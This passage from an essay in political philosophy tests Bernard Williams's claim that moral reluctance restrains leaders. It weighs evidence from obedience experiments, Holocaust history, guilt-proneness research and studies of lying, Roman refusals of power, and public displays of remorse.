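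Systems and limits still depend on people. Public office rests on oaths, and Dobel points out that an oath is worth nothing unless the person who swears it has enough integrity to keep it. He also thinks that officials who answer only to rules and superiors become timid and inflexible. Rozenshtein (2024) similarly argues that the American separation of powers depends on what he calls executive virtues, although lawyers usually assume that a president's personal traits have no bearing on whether, for instance, a pardon is valid. He argues that other institutions should take a president's character into account, to empower good presidents and constrain bad ones. The danger is that politicians will see these virtues mainly in presidents of their own party.

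Thompson is interested in accountability, but he agrees that some limits are too blurred to be self-enforcing. A president may appoint officials who support his policies, but he should not choose prosecutors for their usefulness at the next election. Outsiders find it hard to tell these two kinds of appointment apart, and Thompson thinks a president's own respect for due process may be the only thing that stops him from making the second kind. The virtues Thompson asks for, such as candour and tolerance of opponents, differ from Williams's reluctance because they make a leader willing to let others check him and don't require him to feel anguish.

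Thompson says that when presidents act in secret, citizens have to rely on the presidents' dispositions. He suggests judging a president's disposition by how he treats people with little political influence, since presidents are under the least pressure to respect those people's rights. Franklin Roosevelt, whom Thompson counts among the more fair-minded presidents, did badly on this test. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, he ordered the removal and internment of more than 100,000 people of Japanese ancestry, about 60 per cent of them American citizens.

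Roosevelt did this in the open, in a country with an elected legislature and independent courts. Congress backed him with criminal penalties for anyone who disobeyed, and in 1944 the Supreme Court accepted the government's claim of military necessity and upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The United States did not officially admit that the policy was wrong until 1988, in a law that blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria, and a failure of political leadership". Most of the people who could have checked Roosevelt believed that the internment was necessary, or were not reluctant enough to oppose it.

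## Does moral discomfort hold people back?

Williams claims that only reluctant people have much chance of stopping when an act is unnecessary. This is partly about how people behave, and psychologists and historians have collected some relevant evidence, mostly while studying other questions.

Much of the research on moral discomfort concerns a passing feeling, such as the distress of someone who is hurting another person and can hear him protest. Williams was interested in a lasting disposition. People with this disposition should feel such distress more often, but a scream will upset almost anyone. An experiment in which upset people carry on hurting someone therefore doesn't show that a settled reluctance is useless. The closest thing to Williams's reluctance that psychologists regularly measure is guilt-proneness, a personality trait. Guilt-prone people expect to feel bad if they do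 wrong.

### Obeying in distress

*Behavioral Study of Obedience*, by the psychologist Stanley Milgram (1963), describes an experiment on 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, who thought they were taking part in a study of memory. Each man was told to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising each time, up to 450. The learner was an accountant trained for the part, and he received no shocks. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. If a man hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. If the man kept objecting, the experimenter told him that continuing was "absolutely essential", and finally that he had no other choice.

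Nobody in Milgram's experiment stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 men, or 65 per cent, went all the way to 450. Yale students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about 1 per cent would. Milgram writes in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists expected one person in a thousand to give the maximum shock.

Many of the men were plainly suffering. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, which in three cases became uncontrollable seizures. One observer watched a confident businessman turn into "a twitching, stuttering wreck" within 20 minutes. The businessman pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered that they should stop, but obeyed to the end. On average, the men rated the last few shocks they gave at 13.4 on a 14-point pain scale, so most seem to have believed they were really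 hurting somebody.

In Milgram's experiment, an authority figure falsely claimed that an unnecessary act was necessary, and the men's distress did little to stop them from acting on that claim. Milgram did not measure their dispositions beforehand, so his experiment is evidence only about a passing feeling.

Milgram's evidence is also less damaging to Williams than it looks, because Williams said that reluctance is close to necessary for stopping, not that it is sufficient. To refute him, Milgram would have had to find many men who calmly refused. Milgram reports that those who refused were often highly agitated or even angry, although some just got up from the chair with little protest. He also reports that some men stayed calm throughout, but he doesn't say how many of them obeyed.

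We can't tell from Milgram's totals whether distressed men were more likely to refuse than calm men. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of the men were distressed and 10 were calm. If all 14 men who refused were distressed, then 47 per cent of the distressed men refused and none of the calm men did, as Williams would predict. But if 10 distressed men and four calm men refused, then the calm men were slightly more likely to refuse (40 per cent against 33). The totals would be the same in both cases.

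Milgram's other experiments suggest that distress does change some decisions. Scientific American describes a pilot study in which participants got no feedback from the learner and almost all of them went to 450 volts. When participants sat in the same room and watched the learner receive the shocks, only 40 per cent obeyed to the end. Being closer to the learner was presumably more distressing, which could explain why fewer obeyed. But being in the same room also makes it harder to doubt that the learner is in pain. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) went through Milgram's archive and found that participants who were convinced the learner was suffering were more likely to stop. Some of the men who obeyed calmly may have seen through the experiment.

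The psychologist Jerry Burger also measured a lasting trait, concern for other people. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), he repeated a version of the experiment in which the learner demands to be let out at 150 volts, and for ethical reasons he ended each session at that point. In his basic condition, 70 per cent of participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version. Participants who had scored high for concern on a questionnaire before the experiment voiced reluctance earlier than the rest, but they were no more likely to refuse.

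This is more worrying for Williams, because these people had something like the right disposition, which made them object, and they still gave in. Perhaps more of them would have stopped if Burger had let the sessions continue. But a leader's early objections don't protect anybody if he then does what his advisers ask.

### How killers lived with their distress

Milgram's participants were obliging a scientist for an hour, whereas the men the historian Christopher Browning studied in *Ordinary Men* (1992) killed people. They belonged to Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of nearly 500 men, many of them middle-aged and from Hamburg. In July 1942, the battalion received orders to round up the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów and shoot the women, children and elderly. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was in tears. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up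 to it, and about a dozen accepted.

More men dropped out once the shooting had begun. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to the firing squads got released or found ways to avoid shooting. The others kept going, and the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. That evening the men were depressed and shaken, and they ate little and drank heavily.

Like the leader in Walzer's torture case, Trapp was visibly anguished and gave the order anyway, though nothing justified Trapp's order. His anguish probably explains his offer, which spared a few policemen from having to shoot but didn't save any of the villagers.

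The men's distress also had an effect, though not the one Williams hoped for. Their superiors treated it as a morale problem. In later operations, auxiliaries recruited in the occupied Soviet territories did much of the shooting, while the battalion mostly cleared ghettos and forced people onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. The men found this easier. By the end of 1943, the battalion had helped shoot at least 38,000 Jews and deport about 45,000 more.

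Browning's evidence comes mainly from what former policemen told West German investigators in the 1960s. These men had a motive to say they had been upset, and the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen argued that most of them had killed willingly, out of hatred of Jews. Even if Browning is right about their distress, most of those who stopped shooting cited physical revulsion or weakness rather than conscience. Some may have done this to avoid seeming to criticise their comrades. But an organisation can remove revulsion at blood by keeping people away from it, as this one did.

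The political theorist Hannah Arendt described a different way of dealing with killers' distress. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she asked how Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, overcame the pity that normal people feel when they see others suffer. She thought he redirected this pity so that the killers felt it for themselves. They thought about the horrible things they had to watch and how heavily their duty weighed on them, instead of the horrible things they were doing to people. A man who saw his work this way could take his nausea as proof of how much he was giving up for his country, like the sleepless torturers Dorfman described.

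Arendt was interpreting Himmler's speeches and slogans, and she did not measure how many killers thought this way. But she explains how even strong, sincere discomfort can fail to restrain someone. Some people at Józefów and in Milgram's laboratory stopped because of their distress, while others endured it and continued. Those who continued were not necessarily less distressed, and the businessman who pushed his fist into his forehead was probably more upset than some of the men who left.

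Whether moral discomfort holds a person back seems to depend on what he thinks would relieve it. If he is distressed because he is hurting someone, he has to stop hurting them, but if he is distressed because he has an awful job, he can drink, share the work out, move further away from the victim or take pride in how much he can bear. Williams similarly distinguished concern for other people from concern for oneself as a caring person, and the evidence from the killers suggests that this distinction matters a great deal.

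### Guilt-prone people and other people's money

Studies of guilt-proneness give Williams more support. To measure the trait, researchers ask people how likely they would be to feel bad about various small and large wrongs. In one question, you break the photocopier at work out of frustration, nobody is around, and you leave without telling anyone. In most of the questions, nobody else knows about the wrong, so the questions are about conscience rather than embarrassment.

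Levine, Bitterly and colleagues (2018), in *Who Is Trustworthy*, compared people's guilt-proneness scores with what they did when somebody trusted them. In the simplest version of their game, a partner could keep a dollar or pass it to the participant. A passed dollar grew to $2.50, and the participant could keep everything or return $1.25. The partner was fictitious and always passed the dollar. In another game, the participant knew whether the sum in a jar of coins was odd or even and could earn more by successfully lying about it. The table compares the quarter of participants with the lowest guilt-proneness scores with the quarter with the highest.

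| Participants | Trustworthy choice | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 online | Returning half the money | 36% | 65% |
| 139 in a laboratory | Returning half of some lottery tickets | 35% | 54% |
| 399 online | Telling the truth about the jar | 57% | 82% |
| 292 in a three-part study | Returning half of some lottery tickets | 33% | 52% |

In all four studies, guilt-prone people behaved better. The studies with 139 and 399 participants also measured broad personality traits such as agreeableness, and guilt-proneness predicted behaviour better than those traits did. But the table exaggerates the effect because it leaves out the middle half of participants. Across all participants, the correlations ran from 0.14 to 0.23, so guilt-proneness accounted for only about 2 to 5 per cent of the variation in behaviour. About a third of the most guilt-prone people in the first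 study kept all the money.

A weak effect on a single choice can add up over many choices. If the rates in the first study held over repeated choices, someone in the lowest quarter would take about six of ten chances to exploit a partner, and someone in the highest quarter would take three or four. A minister gets many such chances, so that difference would matter a good deal to the people who rely on him.

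Levine and colleagues also asked whether guilt-prone people returned more to avoid an unpleasant feeling or because they felt responsible for their partner. In two of the studies, participants rated how guilty they would feel about keeping everything and how responsible they felt for what their partner earned. The sense of responsibility explained the link between guilt-proneness and good behaviour, and expected guilt added nothing to the explanation.

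That would suit Williams, who wanted the minister to think about the town and not about how he will feel. But it is hard to tell whether guilt or responsibility accounts for the result, because people's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.81 in the larger of the two studies. People who reported much of one usually reported much of the other.

A later experiment tested responsibility by varying how much the partner entrusted to the participant. The partner now had $20 and passed on either all of it or only $2, and the amount tripled. Guilt-prone people returned a larger share than others did when the partner passed on everything, but not when the partner kept $18. They seem to respond to people who have chosen to depend on them.

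This limits how much a leader's guilt-proneness would protect people. The townspeople trusted their minister about the hospital, so a guilt-prone minister would probably find it hard to lie to them. But a leader can also hurt people who never trusted him, such as foreigners, prisoners or his political opponents. And the people who trust him most may be his colleagues. Levine et al. point out that trustworthy behaviour can be unethical, as when an employee keeps his boss's secret about misconduct. A guilt-prone official might cover up a crime because he can't bear to let down his party.

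Their last experiment tested the effects of both guilt-proneness and a code of conduct. They selected 552 people from the top and bottom thirds for guilt-proneness. Half read a code that stressed responsibility to others, and half read instructions that stressed looking out for themselves. Among people low in guilt-proneness, 39 per cent returned money after the selfish instructions and 63 per cent after the code. Among people high in it, the figures were 61 and 86 per cent. So people low in guilt-proneness who read the code returned money about as often as people high in it who read the selfish instructions.

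Hall and Shklar could take some comfort from this, because rules are easier to change than people. But no participants read neutral instructions, so part of the difference may come from the encouragement to be selfish. Participants also chose within minutes of reading the code, while codes of conduct in real offices have to work on people who read them years ago. Still, the best results came from guilt-prone people who had also read the code, so it makes sense to want both guilt-prone people and a code.

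### Misconduct outside the laboratory

Keeping a dollar is a mild wrong and a small temptation, but two other lines of research concern more serious conduct. Taya Cohen, who worked with Levine on the money games, has studied guilt-proneness among employees. For *Moral Character in the Workplace* (2014), she and her colleagues surveyed working adults repeatedly over three months and found that those with traits such as low guilt-proneness more often did things that harmed their employers or colleagues. The study relied largely on self-reports, a weakness when the subject is misconduct.

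In *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez assessed 476 inmates soon after they entered jail. A year after the inmates' release, the researchers interviewed 332 of them about their arrests and any crimes the police had missed. They also looked up the arrest records of 446, so they could check what people told them. The more guilt-prone inmates were less likely to reoffend.

The Association for Psychological Science's *After Committing a Crime, Guilt and Shame Predict Re-Offense* reports that guilt tends to make people confess, apologise or repair the damage, while shame, a painful feeling about oneself rather than about a particular act, makes some people defensive. Inmates who were prone to shame were more likely to return to crime if they blamed other people, and less likely if they did not.

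These are lasting dispositions, and the researchers measured them before the conduct they were trying to predict. Passing feelings may matter too. Among 1,243 inmates interviewed in prisons for young offenders, those who felt guilty at the start of their sentence reoffended less, and those who felt ashamed reoffended more. But people prone to guilt may also differ in other ways, such as having more self-control or families who help them find work, and an observational study can't fully separate these causes. Even the most guilt-prone people in Tangney's study had ended up in jail, so the trait doesn't eliminate the risk of wrongdoing.

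Guilt and shame are easy to confuse in politics. A minister whose lie comes out may feel guilt because he deceived the town, or shame because everyone now thinks he is a liar. The study of inmates suggests that shame could make him behave worse if he also tends to blame his aides.

### When the unpleasant act is right

None of this shows how people behave when doing something unpleasant would prevent more harm. Philosophers and psychologists often study this with the trolley problem, in which you choose whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets staged a real version for *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). They brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock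 unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The students did not know that no mouse would be shocked.

Only 16 per cent of them declined to press the button. In another group of 83 students, who were asked the same question hypothetically, 34 per cent said they would decline. Most students found the real choice very uncomfortable. The average discomfort rating was 5.34 out of 7, and 59 students gave the maximum. Those who had pressed the button "often seemed apologetic about it", according to Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018).

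The researchers could infer little about what the students had done from how uncomfortable they felt. Students with more empathy for animals felt more uncomfortable, but they were no more or less likely to press the button. Students who generally favoured minimising harm in hypothetical dilemmas felt less uncomfortable, doubted themselves less and pressed the button faster, but weren't significantly more likely to press it. The students rated their discomfort after deciding, and those ratings measure a passing feeling, whereas empathy for animals is a lasting disposition.

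Discomfort seems to have made no difference here either, but that is what Williams would have wanted if pressing the button was right. He asked for people who can do a disagreeable thing when it is necessary and still be troubled by it, and most of these students did that. The result offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that reluctant people will freeze. But the students never faced a case where the act was unnecessary, so we can't tell whether they would have stopped. The experimenters could have tested this by telling some students that the five mice were in danger and leaving evidence in the room that they weren't. Empathetic students might have been quicker to notice it.

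The study has other limits. The victims were mice, and many students suspected a trick. On average they were 55 per cent certain there would be no shocks, though leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results. Only about 30 students declined to press the button, so it is hard to detect small differences between them and the rest. Several critics questioned the comparison between real and hypothetical choices. The original analysis found that students' answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted their choice about imaginary mice but not about real ones. Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that they had too few participants to show that these two results really differed, and called for other laboratories to repeat the experiment.

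### Whether discomfort wears off

Even if reluctance restrains people when they take office, the reluctance may not last. Tillyris feared that decent politicians would become indifferent through practice, and Williams described a minister who slides from lying for a reform to lying for his reputation. Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, looked for this kind of slide in the laboratory.

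PBS NewsHour's *Telling a lie makes way for the brain to keep lying* (2016) describes the task. Eighty adults looked at large pictures of a glass jar containing between £15 and £35 in pennies, and advised a partner, who had a worse view, on how much it held. In some rounds they could gain by misleading the partner. The more often they did this, the bigger their lies became. Lies that helped only the partner did not grow in the same way.

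Some participants did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain that responds to emotionally important things, fell as they went on lying. The size of each drop predicted how much bigger the next lie would be. In a commentary, Engelmann and Fehr (2016) explain that boredom alone does not account for the decline, because the signal did not fade over the session when people were honest. Getting used to the money does not explain it either, since the payouts varied at random and participants could not predict them.

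The researchers suspect that the falling signal reflects discomfort wearing off, but the amygdala also responds to fear, novelty and much else, so the scanner did not measure guilt directly. *Liar, Liar*, a news report by Makin, includes a call for a larger study of other brain regions involved in emotion. It also reports the researchers' suggestion that violence might escalate in the same way, though this experiment provides no evidence of that. Browning's policemen are better evidence, since many of them found later killings easier than the massacre at Józefów.

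The experiment measured a passing reaction over a single session, so it can't show whether guilt-prone people resist the slide, start it later or slide just as fast. This gap is serious because the reluctance criterion has little value if reluctance fades after a few months in power. Still, given the result about whom the lies helped, the minister's lie for the hospital reform, which benefited other people, may have been less corrupting than the smaller lies he told afterwards for himself.

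Discomfort could also do harm by making people feel entitled to act. A leader may think that agonising over a cruel order has earned him the right to give it. Psychologists have studied a related effect called moral licensing, in which people who have just behaved well feel freer to behave badly. In an early experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) let some participants reject sexist statements. These people were then more willing to say that a job would suit a man better than a woman, perhaps because they had already shown that they weren't prejudiced.

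This research has produced mixed results. In 2014, Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to replicate a well-known licensing study and failed. The following year, they combined 91 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found a modest average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. But journals prefer to publish positive results, which inflates averages like this. When Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this bias, one method found an effect of 0.18 and another found no effect. Amanda Rotella and colleagues (2025) found that licensing is much stronger when other people are watching.

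If Rotella and colleagues are right, licensing may depend less on a private tally of good and bad deeds than on what people think they can get away with in front of others. That would be a reason to worry more about leaders who show their discomfort than about those who keep it to themselves. However, these experiments were mostly about good deeds and respectable opinions. Feeling bad about an act before doing it is different and might not give people the same sense of permission. The killers Arendt described suggest that it sometimes does, but we can't tell how often from the licensing experiments.

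### What a test on leaders would need

None of these people had much power. Milgram's participants and Browning's policemen carried out other people's orders. A leader gives orders that others carry out, usually far away, so he is more like the participants in Milgram's pilot study who heard nothing from the victim. He also has advisers who can tell him why the act is necessary, and time to come to believe them. Levine and colleagues cite Schaumberg and Flynn's finding that guilt-prone people tend to emerge as effective leaders, but that research is about who leads and how well, not what leaders do when they could get away with a serious wrong.

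Studies of leaders also have a selection problem. If politics drives out the most reluctant candidates early, as Williams feared, leaders may differ too little in guilt-proneness for a study to detect much effect. The few very reluctant people who do become leaders may be unusual in some other way, such as being better at ignoring their feelings.

A direct test would measure people's reluctance before they gained power and then follow their decisions. It would have to include both necessary and unnecessary cases, and the person deciding must not know which is which. Heads of government are too few for this, but many other officials regularly approve disagreeable acts. Judges sign warrants to search homes, and prison governors decide whether to keep someone in solitary confinement. Researchers could give new judges a questionnaire about guilt and also ask how they would feel about a justified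 search that frightened an innocent family, since ordinary guilt-proneness scales mainly cover plain wrongdoing. Over the next several years, independent reviewers who had not seen the answers could examine a random sample of the warrant applications each judge had granted or refused, and decide whether the evidence had justified a search.

If Williams is right, the reluctant judges will approve clearly fewer unjustified searches and nearly as many justified ones. If they refuse more searches of both kinds, they are no better than the official who refuses at random, and their reluctance is not improving their judgement. The researchers could ask the judges, every few months, how much recent decisions had troubled them, to see whether the discomfort wears off and whether the judges' decisions get worse when it does. The answers would also help test Tillyris's view, since he would expect some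 judges to report that they see exactly what a search does to a family but feel no anguish about it, and to make decisions as good as anyone's.

To separate the feeling from everything else that goes with it, the researchers could also randomly add a short description of the people who live in the house to some applications. If judges who saw the descriptions asked more questions and caught more weak applications, that would be good evidence that concern for the victim improves judgement. If they only felt worse and signed anyway, they would resemble the men in Milgram's laboratory who continued despite their distress.

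Even a clear result would leave some doubt about the most powerful people. A judge signs hundreds of warrants, and reviewers can usually find out whether the police had good evidence. A president may order one or two terrible things in a career, and people may never agree on whether they were necessary. Historians still disagree, for example, about the Allied bombing of German cities late in the Second World War.

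## Can real discomfort be told from performed discomfort?

Researchers can give people a guilt questionnaire before they have any power, but voters have to judge leaders by what they say and do in public. Leaders know this and have been performing reluctance for at least two thousand years.

### Refusing power in Rome

Roman emperors made a ritual of turning down power, which historians call *recusatio imperii*, the refusal of rule. Freudenburg (2014), in *Recusatio as Political Theatre*, credits Augustus, the first emperor, with perfecting it over several decades. In January of 27 BC, Augustus ceremonially handed most of his formal powers back to the Senate and people, and in the following years he kept turning down offices that seemed despotic. He refused one of them on his knees, tearing at his clothes in front of a large audience in a theatre. His own record of his achievements lists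 offices he declined before most of what he did. Freudenburg thinks Augustus gained the powers he kept refusing because he refused them.

His successor, Tiberius, was much worse at it. When the Senate met in September AD 14, he said that only Augustus had been equal to the burden of ruling and that many men should share the work. The historian Tacitus, in *The Annals*, judged the speech "more dignified than convincing". Tiberius had already given the imperial guard its passwords and written to the armies as if he were emperor, and he hesitated only in the Senate. The senators saw through him, but their "sole fear was of seeming to understand him", so they wept, prayed and stretched out their arms towards his knees. One of them, Asinius Gallus, asked Tiberius which part of the government he would like. After a moment's silence, Tiberius said he would rather be excused from all of it. Gallus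 saw that Tiberius was angry and hurriedly explained that the question was only meant to show that the state could not be divided.

The performance fooled few people in the room, but it still worked. The senators had to beg Tiberius to rule in front of one another, so none of them could easily say afterwards that he had seized power. He also found out who would play along. According to Tacitus, he was storing up the senators' words and looks to treat as crimes later. The emperor Claudius used a similar method when he wanted to marry his niece Agrippina, a highly unconventional match. *Civilis Princeps* (Wallace-Hadrill, 1982) describes how a loyal friend manoeuvred the Senate into making an "unsolicited" request for the marriage, and Claudius asked who he was, a mere citizen, to resist the will of the community.

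However, Freudenburg observes that Romans might take a refusal as sincere or hypocritical, depending partly on their politics. Even Tiberius may have meant what he said. Rowe argues in *Luctatio civitatis* that Tiberius wanted to share power with colleagues, as Augustus had done, and never tried to refuse it. The Senate would not appoint any colleagues. Rowe points out that Tiberius soon obtained a share of power for his adopted son Germanicus and later took other partners. If Rowe is right, Tacitus, who was as alert to hypocrisy as any historian, mistook a sincere request for a pretence.

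Timonen finds that ancient biographers judged a would-be emperor's attitude to power by his ritual public show of unwillingness. This was a poor test, because every candidate knew he was supposed to appear unwilling.

### Taking credit for the sin

Claiming to feel guilty can also be a way of boasting. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs. After the war he wrote in Technology Review of the "troubled sense of responsibility" among the people who had worked on them, and Time's *Expiation* reported this as a frank admission of guilt on behalf of science. His article also contains the famous line that the physicists had "known sin". The mathematician John von Neumann, who had also worked on the bomb, reportedly remarked that some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin.

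Von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam reported the remark in a passage about Oppenheimer in his memoir, *Adventures of a Mathematician* (1976), nineteen years after von Neumann died. People now repeat it in several wordings. It is one friend's memory of a joke, so it is weak evidence about what Oppenheimer felt.

Neither man was a close friend of Oppenheimer's. In *Stanislaus Ulam's Interview*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, Ulam calls Oppenheimer "a good actor", though he is talking about Oppenheimer's wartime disputes with the physicist Edward Teller. He adds that von Neumann did not especially like him, but gave "tremendously objective" testimony when the government investigated Oppenheimer in 1954. *Of Martians, aerodynamics, and fathering the bomb*, a letter in Physics Today, gives the joke some support by saying that Oppenheimer often claimed not to want to be known as the father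 of the atomic bomb, but was frequently proud of his part in it. His pride doesn't show that his guilt was false, since a man can be proud of solving a very hard problem and horrified by what people did with the solution. Ulam thought that nobody could really know another person's motives.

### Pretence, showmanship and self-deception

People who call a leader's discomfort a performance may mean that he is pretending, making use of a real feeling, or fooling himself.

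A leader who fakes discomfort acts as though he feels it when he doesn't, as Tacitus thought Tiberius was doing. Observers have some hope of catching such a leader, because he is lying.

A leader can also show a sincere feeling for effect. Suppose a minister has been sleeping badly since he lied to a town about its hospital. When the lie comes out, his press secretary suggests that he mention his lost sleep in an interview, and he does. He is calculating, but he really does have trouble sleeping. If von Neumann's joke about Oppenheimer was fair, Oppenheimer probably did the same. Citizens who discover the calculation may wrongly conclude that the feeling was false.

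A leader who deceives himself believes he is troubled because he likes to think of himself as someone who would be, so observers have no lie to detect. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves partly because it helps them deceive others. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel tested this in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (2017). They gave people a reason to persuade others that a man was likeable, or that he was not, and let them decide how many videos of him to watch. People tended to gather evidence that suited their task, came to believe their own case, and were more persuasive as a result. If leaders do the same, one who needs the public to think he is anguished may convince himself first.

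A minister who deceives himself in this way is close to what Williams called self-indulgent. He may have strong feelings and cry real tears, but the feelings are about the sort of man he is. He would probably discover this only when acting on his supposed reluctance meant giving something up.

### Shooting and crying

People may agree that someone's anguish is sincere but disagree about what it is worth. Israelis have argued about this for decades under the name "shooting and crying" (*yorim ve-bokhim* in Hebrew). Critics use the phrase for soldiers, writers and film-makers who express anguish about what they did in a war but don't change their minds about doing it.

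A book usually known in English as *The Seventh Day* is one of the best-known targets of this complaint. It records conversations among young soldiers from Israel's kibbutzim, or collective farms, soon after the war of June 1967, and many of them described their distress at killing. Critics made the same complaint about Ari Folman's animated film *Waltz with Bashir* (2008), which follows his attempt to recover his memories of being a soldier in Lebanon in 1982. That year, a Lebanese Christian militia allied with Israel massacred Palestinians in the Sabra and Shatila camps. The Israeli columnist Gideon Levy, one of the film's harshest critics, thought it made Israelis feel good about themselves.

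These critics can accept that the tears are real. They object that the audience thinks about the soldier's pain instead of the people he shot, and admires a country whose soldiers feel so much. The country can then fight the next war the same way with a clearer conscience. Hall similarly objects that the theory of dirty hands casts leaders as martyrs.

Defenders reply that most of these soldiers were conscripts or reservists, and that many thought the war was necessary. A man who believes both that he had to fight and that killing is terrible is being honest when he says so. Williams and Walzer would want him to feel this way, and it seems unfair to treat him as worse than a comrade who felt nothing. Troubled soldiers may also behave better during the war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer quotes a soldier from *The Seventh Day* who remembered his battalion commander warning the company not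 to touch the civilians in Nablus.

Defenders also point out that soldiers who talk about their guilt tell the public what happened. Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans founded in 2004, publishes soldiers' accounts of their service in the occupied Palestinian territories. Some critics on the left have called this "shooting and crying" as well. But the accounts describe what particular units did, and the group campaigns to end the occupation, so its members are asking for more than sympathy.

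The history of *The Seventh Day* suggests a way to decide between the two sides. In 2015 the documentary *Censored Voices* played the original tapes, on which some soldiers described killing prisoners and driving civilians from their homes. The film blames the military censor for keeping much of this out of the book, while the historian Martin Kramer has argued that the book's own editors made many of the cuts. Either way, readers in 1967 got the soldiers' anguish without many of the facts that would have let them ask who gave the orders. The more such facts a confession includes, the stronger the defenders' reply to the critics.

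### How well people detect false remorse

People are only slightly better than chance at telling when somebody is lying, although most think they can. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of studies in which nearly 25,000 people judged, without special equipment, whether others were telling the truth. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time on average. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the true statements and 47 per cent of the lies. People with relevant professional experience, such as police officers, did no better than the rest.

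Suppose that half of the leaders who say they are anguished are sincere, and that voters judge them at these rates, believing 61 per cent of the sincere leaders and 53 per cent of the others. When voters believed a leader, the chance that he was sincere would be about 54 per cent, only slightly higher than the 50 per cent chance before they watched him.

Two years later, Bond and DePaulo found that judges hardly differed in their ability to detect lies, but speakers differed a good deal in how honest they seemed, whether or not they were lying. People who seem honest whatever they say have an advantage in politics, so elections may fill high office with the people whose displays of discomfort are hardest to judge.

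These studies mostly used short clips of strangers who had little to lose, and observers may do better when the stakes are high or they know the speaker well. But outside the laboratory, people seldom catch liars by watching them. Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002) asked students how they had discovered a lie someone had told them. Most had found out later, from other people or physical evidence, and only about 2 per cent had relied entirely on how the liar behaved at the time.

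Remorse might be easier to judge than ordinary statements because a convincing facial expression is hard to produce on demand. For *Crocodile Tears* (2012), Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues filmed 31 Canadian students describing real wrongs they had done, once with genuine remorse and once with faked remorse, and coded nearly 300,000 frames. When the students were faking, they showed a wider range of emotions, were more likely to switch between negative and positive ones without a neutral expression in between, and hesitated more as they spoke.

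So there may be real differences between true and false remorse, but trained coders had to work frame by frame to find them, in a small group of students. The result about hesitation should also make voters cautious, because a leader who pauses and stumbles through an apology may look troubled by his conscience when he is trying to think of what to say.

Courts have to judge remorse all the time. In *Remorse and Criminal Justice* (2016), the legal scholar Susan Bandes reviewed the evidence and found that an apparent lack of remorse is one of the most powerful influences on sentencing in the United States, including on whether a defendant receives the death penalty. She found no evidence that judges or jurors can evaluate remorse accurately in a courtroom, and some evidence that race and other improper factors distort their judgement. A defendant may look blank because he is frightened, comes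 from a culture in which people hide their feelings, or is taking medication. In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the state had forced a man to take an antipsychotic drug during his trial, and Justice Anthony Kennedy warned that such drugs could affect how a jury saw a defendant's contrition.

Bandes also found little evidence that defendants who appear remorseful in court are more likely to obey the law afterward. This doesn't contradict the finding that guilt-prone inmates reoffended less, because psychologists measured those inmates' proneness to guilt with questionnaires that had no bearing on their sentences. A defendant speaking to a judge has a strong incentive to look sorry. A leader explaining a terrible decision to voters is in a position much more like the defendant's than the inmates'.

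### What people infer from hesitation

Besides reading faces, observers notice whether a decision seemed hard. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (2013), Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro told participants about two men who each found a wallet full of cash in a car park. One decided quickly what to do, and the other decided only after long thought. Participants thought worse of the quick decider when both men kept the money, and better of him when both returned it. They took his speed as a sign of certainty, and his certainty as a sign that he had no mixed motives.

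Williams reasons roughly this way about ministers who lie easily, and people also seem to agree with him when the act might be justified. In *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett asked participants about people who had answered dilemmas such as whether to push one man to his death to save five. Participants rated those who refused as more moral and trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in a game. But among those who chose the sacrifice, they trusted a person who found the decision difficult more than one who found it easy. If the potential victim had said he was willing to die, participants preferred the person who respected his wish, even though that meant killing him.

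Everett and colleagues (2021) later tested the main result on leaders, with nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants placed less trust in leaders who were willing to sacrifice some people to save more, but more trust in leaders who wanted to help everyone equally, for instance by sending medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good. People therefore seem to object to the willingness to harm rather than to reasoning from consequences itself. The study did not vary how hard the leaders found their decisions, so it neither supports nor undermines the finding about difficulty.

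These experiments all measure what observers believe, and the observers may be wrong. Some evidence supports them. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro (2011) found that students who more readily endorsed such sacrifices scored somewhat higher on measures of psychopathic and manipulative traits. But their answers were hypothetical, and the experiment with the mice suggested that such answers may not reliably predict what people do.

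*Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016), by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, compared people's hesitation with their later behaviour. In one experiment, people could help somebody either straight away or after checking the cost. Observers put more trust in those who helped without checking, and these people were in fact more trustworthy in a later game. But people were also more likely to help without checking when they knew observers would find out how they had decided.

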